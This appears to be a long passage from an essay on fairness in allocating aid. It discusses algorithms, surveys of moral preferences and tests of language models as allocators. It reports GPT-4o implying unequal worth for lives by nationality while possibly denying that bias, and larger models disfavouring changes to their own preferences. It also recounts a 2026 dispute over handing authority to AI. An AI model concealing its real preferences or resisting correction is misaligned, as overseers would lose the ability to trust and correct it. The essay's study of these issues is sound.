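The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations to see where it would have sent them. The Gini index in this table is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

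| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | 5% | 20% |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent somewhat more of it to poor areas and still shortened the typical drive. The simulation included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers faced, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

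The evidence on fairness comes from interviews. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complicated decisions "wholeheartedly" trusted it by the end. According to Lee and colleagues, all the participants said that the inclusion of several groups, along with the charity's openness and concern for fairness, had made the algorithm seem fairer. But there was no comparison group, eight participants left before the end, and those who stayed had spent hours with the researchers. One donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to trust the people building it. Almost everyone also liked that a dispatcher would still choose from the recommended organisations, so they were not endorsing an algorithm that decides alone.

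Seeing everyone's weights did not always build trust. One volunteer found that staff cared less than she did about poverty and access to food. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the charity less.

The people who would eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and the researchers thought the clients knew too little about how deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. This is a serious gap, since even people who know a benefit claimant can misjudge what claimants want. It is also avoidable, as Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) includes making decisions about a programme among the ways its clients can take part.

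### Choosing among equally good kidney matches

People who need a kidney sometimes have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between these patient-donor pairs, so that one patient's donor gives to a second patient and the second patient's donor gives to the first. Swaps can also involve more than two pairs. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but several sets often tie. For example, if one pair could swap with either of two others, somebody has to decide which patient goes without a transplant.

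Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break these ties. They first asked 100 people which facts about a patient an allocation policy should and should not consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour and general health, although the question had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five each day before their diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission.

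The researchers turned the answers into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that

**probability of choosing patient i over patient j = p_i / (p_i + p_j)**

where p is a patient's score. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that people would choose the first over the second 1 / 1.236 = 81% of the time. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

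Using these scores as moral weights would be a bad mistake, because they measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they value that patient's life. If everyone slightly preferred the younger of two patients, the older one's score would fall towards zero. The scores of the seven patient types below the top one add up to only 0.48, so an allocator that maximised the total score would save one patient of the top type rather than seven patients, one of each other type.

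Freedman and colleagues avoid this by running the algorithm twice. The first run ignores the scores and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. The second run maximises the total score among sets of swaps that include at least Q patients. Survey respondents never had to choose between two patients and three, and the algorithm doesn't use their answers to make that choice. Public dislike of drinkers therefore cannot reduce the number of transplants in any round.

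It gives the drinkers themselves much less protection. In simulations of five years of matching, about 61.7% of pairs found a match with or without the scores, but with them the top type of patient found one nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order. A committee using this method would need to agree only on how to rank the patient types, which is easier than agreeing on numbers.

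The design also never reduces the number of transplants to make the allocation fairer. Most of the prospective jurors in the colon cancer experiment preferred a test for everyone to one that saved 100 more lives, so they might object to that. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these weights on real patients.

### What a fairness rule costs

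The *price of fairness* is the highest total benefit possible without a fairness rule minus the highest total possible with it. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, also express it as a ratio of the two totals. Comparing an algorithm with current practice does not measure this loss. The food charity's algorithm was fairer and more efficient than its dispatchers, but an algorithm designed only to minimize distance might have shortened the drives further.

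Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, provide figures from which to calculate one. GetCalFresh is an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps. It spent about $400 a day on Google advertisements in San Diego, where 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home. Only about 7% of the resulting applications came from Spanish speakers, who cost more to reach. The researchers measured what different budgets would achieve in a day:

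| Budget | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on English advertisements | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% on Spanish advertisements | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% on Spanish advertisements | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| All on Spanish advertisements | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

The third row is calculated using the researchers' assumption that results change in proportion to the budget. Requiring Spanish speakers to make up 23% of applicants lowers the total from 39 to 31 applications a day, a "price of fairness" of 8 applications, or about 20%. The rule adds about four Spanish speakers a day and loses about 12 English speakers.

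The researchers then asked 1,532 Americans, all Democrats or Republicans, to choose between pairs of such budgets. Some saw options based on real costs and others saw invented ones. With the costs in the table, 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans most preferred the budget with the most applications. The rest would give up some applications to reach more Spanish speakers. Only 157 Republicans saw this version, so the margin of error is about eight points, too large to tell whether a majority of Republicans preferred the budget with the most applications.

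With a second set of real costs, which made Spanish speakers cheaper to reach, the shares were 26% and 46%. The researchers describe the trade-off as six English speakers for each Spanish speaker in the first version and three in the second, yet respondents' opinions barely changed. This is consistent with *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (Meier, 2023), which reports that such public judgements are generally intuitive and do not involve explicit trade-offs. Respondents had also learned that 23% of poor adults in San Diego spoke Spanish, which may have made that share look like the correct answer.

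A differently worded question produced the opposite result. Asked whether to recruit one Spanish speaker or six English speakers, most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues argue that people want a reasonable balance across a whole programme, and that answers to this question don't show it. The question also overstated the tradeoff, since the figures in the table imply a loss of about three English speakers for each Spanish speaker, not six.

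A fixed moral weight cannot represent the wish for balance. At every point in the table, gaining one more Spanish-speaking applicant means losing about 2.9 English-speaking ones. If a Spanish speaker's application counts for more than 2.9 English speakers' applications, an allocator should spend the whole budget on Spanish advertisements. If it counts for less, the allocator should spend nothing on them. People who choose a budget in between must think that the weight should fall as Spanish speakers approach their fair share. To follow their choices, an expected-value allocator would need either a weight that falls in this way or a separate rule about shares.

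GetCalFresh changed its advertising to bring in roughly the 23% share, a rare case of a survey about fairness altering a real allocation. But the researchers had not translated the survey into Spanish or aimed it at people on food stamps. Also, the English speakers who never saw an advertisement would not know that they had missed out.

### When one group is harder to assess

Some fairness rules reduce the benefit of aid by far more than 20%. Suppose an agency has 100 places in a programme and two districts of 1,000 people, each with 100 people in need. It can identify everyone in need in the first district, but it has no useful data on the second, so only 10% of places there would reach someone in need.

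| Rule | Places in the first district | Places in the second district | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach as many people in need as possible | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reach the same share of those in need in each district | 9 | 91 | 18 |
| Maximise the product of the numbers reached | 50 | 50 | 55 |

The second rule, *equal opportunity*, uses 91 places on guesswork, though it sounds reasonable. If the second district had more people but still only 100 in need, guesses would succeed less often and the rule would reach fewer people. With 10,000 people there, it would reach only about two, and the ratio between 100 and the number reached would keep growing with the district's population. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the ratio between the greatest possible benefit and the benefit achieved can grow without limit under equal opportunity, but is bounded under the third rule, *proportional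 fairness*. In this example, proportional fairness can never lose more than half the benefit.

This is a practical problem for aid because the places with the worst data are often remote or at war. An agency that promised them equal treatment might do better to spend some of the money finding out who needs help there.

### Choices that change from day to day

A model of someone's values is only useful if the person's answers stay similar over time. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some pairs each time. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when one patient was the obvious choice and 86% to 88% of the time when the choice was controversial. Only five people never changed an answer.

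The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs and models of different people agreed on 73%, so a person's two models differed almost as much as models of different people did. Some of the disagreement between a person's two models comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. Even models of a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly agreed only 89% of the time. Changes in people's own judgement therefore explain about nine of the 20 percentage points of disagreement.

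Answers changed most when a person's model gave the two patients similar scores. This may partly defend the method, since someone who sees little difference between two patients may reasonably pick either. Averaging over many people would also cancel out random changes, and researchers can repeat questions to find out which answers are firm. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the result still matters to the patients. Close cases also best show where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other, so the most informative answers for training a model are the least reliable. An allocator could draw lots in such cases, as it could for households near a cut-off for cash aid.

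### Reasons that a weighted sum leaves out

Simple models can also misrepresent how people think. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot capture. For example, someone might think it matters whether a patient has children to care for, but not how many, while a weighted sum would give a parent of four twice as much credit as a parent of two. Four participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Although 13 thought AI could be useful, 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a lot of human oversight.

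More complicated models don't easily solve this, because they need more answers than most people will give. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees for the food charity, but the weighted sum was more accurate. In the kidney exchange study, a model with one fixed effect each for age, drinking and cancer ranked the eight patients in the same order as the separate scores did, once what appear to be swapped rows in the published table are corrected. A simple model may therefore rank familiar cases well enough, but it is more likely to fail on unusual ones, and it can't be used to tell a patient what reasons the participants had in mind. Some of the food charity's participants chose their written rules over the learned model for this reason, after the model had picked up a preference they rejected.

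### How averaging shrinks a minority's influence

Combining people's models creates a different problem, which is how it affects minorities. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) applied the approach to 18.25 million choices by 1.3 million people about whom a self-driving car should spare. It proposed learning each person's weights and averaging them. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse how averaging affects a minority whose members all share one view.

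It might seem that a group with 20% of the people would get its way in 20% of disputes. In their model it always gets less, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement:

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Share of disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|
| One third | 18% |
| Half | 16% |
| Five sixths | 6% |

Those figures assume that everyone answers honestly. If both groups exaggerate to pull the average their way, the majority can always cancel out the minority's answers. Whenever the outcome is stable, the majority wins every dispute. Benefit claimants, who are outnumbered in any average of public opinion, would have good reason to worry about an allocator built this way.

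The food charity's algorithm combined rankings with a Borda count instead of averaging weights, but Feffer and colleagues note that this method does not necessarily prevent strategic voting. Lee and colleagues did not expect this to be a problem for the charity, because each person's model votes on so many unpredictable donations that nobody could work out how to benefit by lying. Their reasoning is plausible for one volunteer, but less so for an organised group that always wants the same thing, such as more food for its own neighbourhood.

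An allocator could instead pick one person's model at random for each decision. A 20% minority would then win 20% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. Over thousands of food deliveries, this might share power acceptably. It would be much harder to defend to a patient who was denied a kidney because the computer drew the model of a stranger who disapproved of drinking. Giving each group a fixed share of the votes, as the food charity did, is easier to explain, though somebody still has to set the shares.

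### A say in everything except the budget

Taking part can make people more forgiving of whoever runs the system. Eight of the participants came to see the food charity more favourably or sympathise with it more, some because they had discovered how hard the choices were. Lee and colleagues welcome this because it could make people more tolerant of trade-offs. A sceptic could say the charity had won support for its way of rationing food without having to discuss why there was so little, and without consulting the people who were short of it.

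In a clearer example, the food stamp survey let respondents divide the $400 a day between English and Spanish speakers, but not ask for more. If results kept rising in proportion to spending, about $600 a day would have brought in 36 English speakers and 11 Spanish speakers. Spanish speakers would have had their 23% share, and at least as many English speakers would have applied as when all the money went on English advertisements. Many people on both sides might have preferred that to either of the sacrifices the survey offered.

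In *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) draw on Detroit's food sovereignty movement to argue that new technology is often governed from above and only in reaction to problems, which leaves marginalised communities with little power until after the harm has occurred. Lee and colleagues accept that a design tool will not by itself give everyone equal power, and that poorer participants may lack the time or resources to use one.

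In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young responds to critics of participation by arguing that affected people can direct technology towards problems they have identified themselves. That requires asking them before the task is fixed. Participation was still useful at the food charity, where staff learned that volunteers minded long drives less than staff had assumed, and a volunteer found grounds to criticise the staff's priorities. But an agency that invites people to set the weights should also tell them who set the budget and how to challenge it. Otherwise the agency can cite their participation as consent to a shortage they had no chance to dispute.

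## General-purpose AI models as allocators

The food charity in Pittsburgh spent a year building a rule from people's choices. An agency in a hurry could instead describe its cases to a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT or Claude, and ask who should get aid first. The model would answer immediately, but its answer would depend on moral weights that nobody at the agency had chosen.

### Nine models and one kidney

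In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Other researchers had already put the same choices to people. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Google's Gemini and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Companies have since released much stronger models, which might choose differently.

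The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in one or more of age, drinking and number of dependent relatives. Each model judged the full set 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly chose the same patient as the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices often differed from people's when the number of dependents varied. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models chose the patient with more when nothing else differed, but diverged from people's choices when age and drinking differed too.

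The second test used eight imaginary patients from the kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues, in which 289 people had compared them. All the models' rankings matched people's for the top two and the bottom two. For the middle four, people gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models gave more weight to drinking. Only two of the Gemini models ranked all eight patients in the same order as people did.

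Some models decided every case by a single trait. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible, and might pass over a younger patient who both drank heavily and had had cancer. A rule that lets one trait override all others in effect gives that trait infinite moral weight. Some Kenyans and Ghanaians gave a child's life infinite weight, but doing the same for drinking is much harder to defend.

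In the third test, the models agreed with the public when more than 90% of people made the same choice, but in several contested cases most models chose the patient most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to obesity and time spent waiting. On years gained, the models were closer than the public to an allocator that maximises expected value. Many people seem to think that waiting longer gives a patient a stronger claim to a kidney, even though it does not increase the good the kidney would do.

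### A reluctance to toss a coin

Across the 14 pairs in the first test, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human figure reflects disagreement among many people, while each model's figure comes from asking one system repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using a model would also be asking one system repeatedly.

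A model that always follows the majority could have a large practical effect. If 60% of people would give a kidney to one type of patient and 40% to another, the model would give the second type no kidneys over 100 such cases.

The researchers then let the models toss a coin instead of choosing. People used this option in nearly every kind of case, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, though still much less than people. The models also rarely declined to choose by answering that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that they needed more information.

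A doctor who gets a confident recommendation from a model may not realise that the case would have split the public. The model could report that the case is contested and leave the choice to a person. It should not necessarily toss a coin whenever people would. In the vaccine experiment in 14 countries, people disliked a lottery as a policy, so they may object to an institution tossing a coin even if they want that option when they have to choose themselves.

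### Training models on people's choices

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 30 kidney choices from each of 132 people, then tested whether the models could predict ten more choices by the same people. In a second version, people could also toss a coin.

| System | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin toss, before | With a coin toss, after |
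|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Before training, the models did barely better than random guessing, which would be right half the time with two options. Training helped a lot, but a decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well as the best model. The language model added almost nothing for patients described by three known facts, and a patient could also check a short decision tree by hand.

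After training, the models did start to toss coins, but usually not when the person had. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

### Rates of exchange between lives

An agency could avoid some surprises by measuring a model's weights before using it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed a method for this that does not rely on what the model reports about its own values:

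1. They write short descriptions of outcomes, such as the survival of a certain number of people from one country.
2. They show the model two outcomes and ask which it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B". They repeat each question with the options in both orders.
3. They give every outcome a *utility*, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. Each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for inconsistent answers.
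4. For each country, they fit a curve that shows how utility rises with the number of lives, N.
5. They find the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves are equally high. The ratio between these numbers is the *exchange rate*.

The formulas for the third and fourth steps are

**probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))**

**U(N) = a × ln(N) + b**

Φ turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. In the second formula, a measures how much the model's choices respond to numbers, and b measures how much they favour that country regardless of the numbers.

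The researchers fitted utilities to 23 models' choices among 500 outcomes and found that larger models were more consistent. The largest preferred x to y, y to z and z to x less than 1% of the time. But GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Arctotherium, a blogger who later applied a similar method to newer models, gives the original study's full order for GPT-4o. Nigerian lives ranked first, valued at roughly 20 times American lives, followed by those of Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans.

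Giving priority to the worse off might explain why Nigerians ranked first, but it hardly explains a tenfold gap between Japan and the United States. An allocator that used these weights would save one Japanese person over nine Americans. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

### How a slight lean becomes ten to one

The exchange rates are much less solid than they look. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is

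**e^((b_1 − b_2) / a)**

Suppose a model faces equal numbers of Japanese and American lives and chooses the Japanese 59% of the time. If the two variances add up to 1, the gap between the utilities is 0.23. The exchange rate then depends on a:

| How strongly choices respond to numbers (a) | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.3 |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same mild preference can produce a ratio of 1.3 or 10. A high exchange rate may mean that the model strongly favours one nationality, or only that its choices barely depend on how many people are saved. GiveWell had the same problem in its pilot survey, where people's answers depended only weakly on how well a vaccine worked.

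Critics also object to the prompt's wording, which gives the model no way to answer that all lives count equally. A model with no preference may pick whichever option comes first. The researchers average over both orders to correct for this, but a small preference with some other cause can still produce a large ratio. The prompt also describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and has the model choose which implied world it would prefer. News that ten Nigerians have survived may imply something different about the world from news that ten Americans have. The model could be responding to that difference rather than comparing the value of their lives.

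Under this logarithmic curve, saving 1,000 people instead of 100 adds only as much utility as saving ten instead of one. Suppose a model can save 200 people for certain or take an even chance of saving either 1,000 or 20. The gamble saves 510 people on average, but the average logarithm of its outcomes is 4.95, against 5.30 for the certain option, so the model should refuse the gamble. Mazeika and colleagues found that the larger a model was, the closer its utility for a gamble came to the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. A model that maximises expected utility in this way would not maximise the expected number of lives saved.

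### What newer tests found

Later studies have tested models on other kinds of allocation but have not repeated the comparison of nationalities. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models assigned tasks to a simulated community whose members differed from each other. Most maximised the group's output even when this produced severe inequality. The models' choices changed when the researchers limited the length of their answers or applied social pressure. A model's general ability, as measured by popular chatbot rankings, poorly predicted how well it allocated.

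*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up the social budgets of Spain and Germany. All four distorted the real pattern of European welfare spending in a similar way, and a model's country of origin did not predict its choices. Only Claude adapted noticeably to each country, and it still did not reproduce the differences between the two welfare systems. Departing from current spending is not necessarily a mistake, since current budgets may be bad, but Spanish and German voters have had some say in those budgets and had none in the models' allocations.

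The models in that study gave much the same budget each time, whereas *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences change with the way the options are presented. Both findings can hold, because a model can answer one question the same way each time and still answer a reworded version differently. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both the language and the wording of political questionnaires affected where a model seemed to stand, and that rewording sometimes reversed the direction of the shift between languages.

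People are inconsistent in this way too, as Republicans' answers about "food stamps" and "welfare" showed. But a model's sensitivity to wording could affect every case in a country, while one official's affects only that official's cases. An aid agency that instructed a model in French for Niger and in English for Nigeria might unknowingly apply different moral weights in the two countries.

### What developers ask of their models

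The Model Spec is OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under it, models should use judgement where their instructions run out, but remain faithful to what people intend and subject to human oversight.

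Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should not decide what is good for people and then bring it about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the spec's warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what people really want or which future a society should have. The model may point out consequences that a person has overlooked, but the person decides. The model must also support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had described benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously.

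Under these rules, a model should not redirect aid on its own initiative, even if the change would save lives. If an agency told it to rank programmes by cost per death averted, it would be doing its job by complying, and the agency would have to answer any objection to that goal. But an agency may ask only that the model put those in greatest need first, which leaves the model to decide how to weigh different needs. A careful model would point this out and ask the agency. Most decisions about who goes without aid are difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

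The rules also cover the people who instruct a model more fully than the people affected by what it does. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work. A family applying for food aid may be none of these. The model should consider the family's circumstances as part of acting with care, but it must follow the agency's intent.

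Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. According to Mowshowitz, it emphasises Claude's character and virtue, while OpenAI relies more on principles and rules of action. A model trained for good character might notice that a formula treats some group cruelly in a way no rule anticipated, but an agency would find it harder to predict the model's response. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reports that a spokesperson said Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, but does not quote the constitution itself.

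### Politicians, an AI or both

In a 2020 study by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, the public also seemed to want people to keep the final say. In an online experiment, they asked 572 people about three ways to set the European Union's budget: by politicians alone, by an AI alone, or by politicians with an AI's advice.

Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. They saw no difference in the quality of the process or its results when politicians had AI advice, but they tended to regard a decision by the AI alone as illegitimate. AI advice therefore did little harm to legitimacy and did not increase it.

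The experiment took place two years before ChatGPT, and few people feel they personally gain or lose from the EU's budget. The experiment also treated advising and deciding as clearly separate, but in experiments by Krügel and colleagues, people followed an AI's moral advice about as readily as a human's. If politicians approved nearly everything an AI suggested, the public might come to see the AI as the decision-maker, an arrangement it had rejected.

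### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the news site Axios published a report by Mills that many people at Anthropic expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI, and thought that in many cases humanity should. On this view, refusing to give an AI control would be irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters. This argument uses expected-value reasoning to decide who should make decisions.

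The report cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An essay he wrote in 2024 was closer to the subject of aid. It described, as a possibility and not a plan, an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement that might derive from human values. But rewarding people is different from meeting their needs.

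Rival executives had been arguing against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it was "extraordinarily common" for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it.

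Amodei replied on X the same day, denying that he believed people should "surrender human free will" to AI and calling the suggestion "absurd". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei also said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination".

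Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Axios told Castro it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that the post did not address Amodei's earlier remarks.

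The executives mostly agree in their stated positions. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and Amodei rejects AI government, though both their companies sell systems that do more and more work on their own. They disagree mainly about which decisions count as governing, and nobody in the dispute said whether allocating aid is one of them.

Allocating aid could be seen as either a task or a form of governing. For an agency, choosing which districts get food is a task with a budget and a deadline, but for people in those districts it is close to being governed. Amodei's example of a self-driving car does not help much, because everyone in the car wants to arrive alive, and crash statistics can show whether the machine is the better driver. The people programme A would save and the residents of programme C's remote district want the same $1 million spent differently, and no record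 of past performance can show which group should lose out.

### What greater ability would change

A more capable AI would make better predictions, and several of the complaints about formulas were really about bad predictions. Britain's liver score predicted that a tumour would lengthen a patient's life, and Jordan's formula could count an old refrigerator's high electricity use as a sign of wealth. An AI that understood each case would make fewer such errors, which could spare many people harm and remove some of the anger.

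Greater ability would not settle objections to the goal. Even with an exact forecast of how many people each programme would save, someone would still have to decide whether a death averted in C's district should count more than one elsewhere, and by how much. Greater ability could even make a bad choice of weights harder to notice. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resembled each other more, so an agency that consulted models from three companies might find the same bias in all three. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers did not find that the models resisted retraining.

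The same study replaced a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose profiles came from American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that were not in its training. But no real citizens debated the new weights, so people who lost out under them would have no reason to feel represented.

Objections to having an AI decide would probably weaken as it built up a good record, because some of the distrust is doubt about machines' competence. British respondents were only slightly averse to an AI that performed as well as an official at deciding benefit claims. But greater competence would not address the objection of Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, who told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". It also would not satisfy people who want to be able to vote the decision-maker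 out.

Capable AI could help most with objections to the process. Jordan's aid fund had hundreds of appeals for each member of staff. An AI could hear each appeal in the applicant's dialect, ask about details such as why they were spending more than they earned, and explain which fact had counted against them. But the explanation would be useful only if it matched how the system made the decision, and GPT-4o's answers could contradict a preference shown in its choices. The agency would have to test the explanations, for example by changing the fact that supposedly decided a case and checking whether the decision changed.

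An appeal also needs someone with the authority to reverse the decision and the money to pay for the aid. A far more capable chatbot could have told Azmat, the Rohingya refugee whose aid was cut off over a biometric record, exactly what had gone wrong. But Azmat would still have had no food unless the agency had given the chatbot, or a person it could reach, the power to restore the aid.
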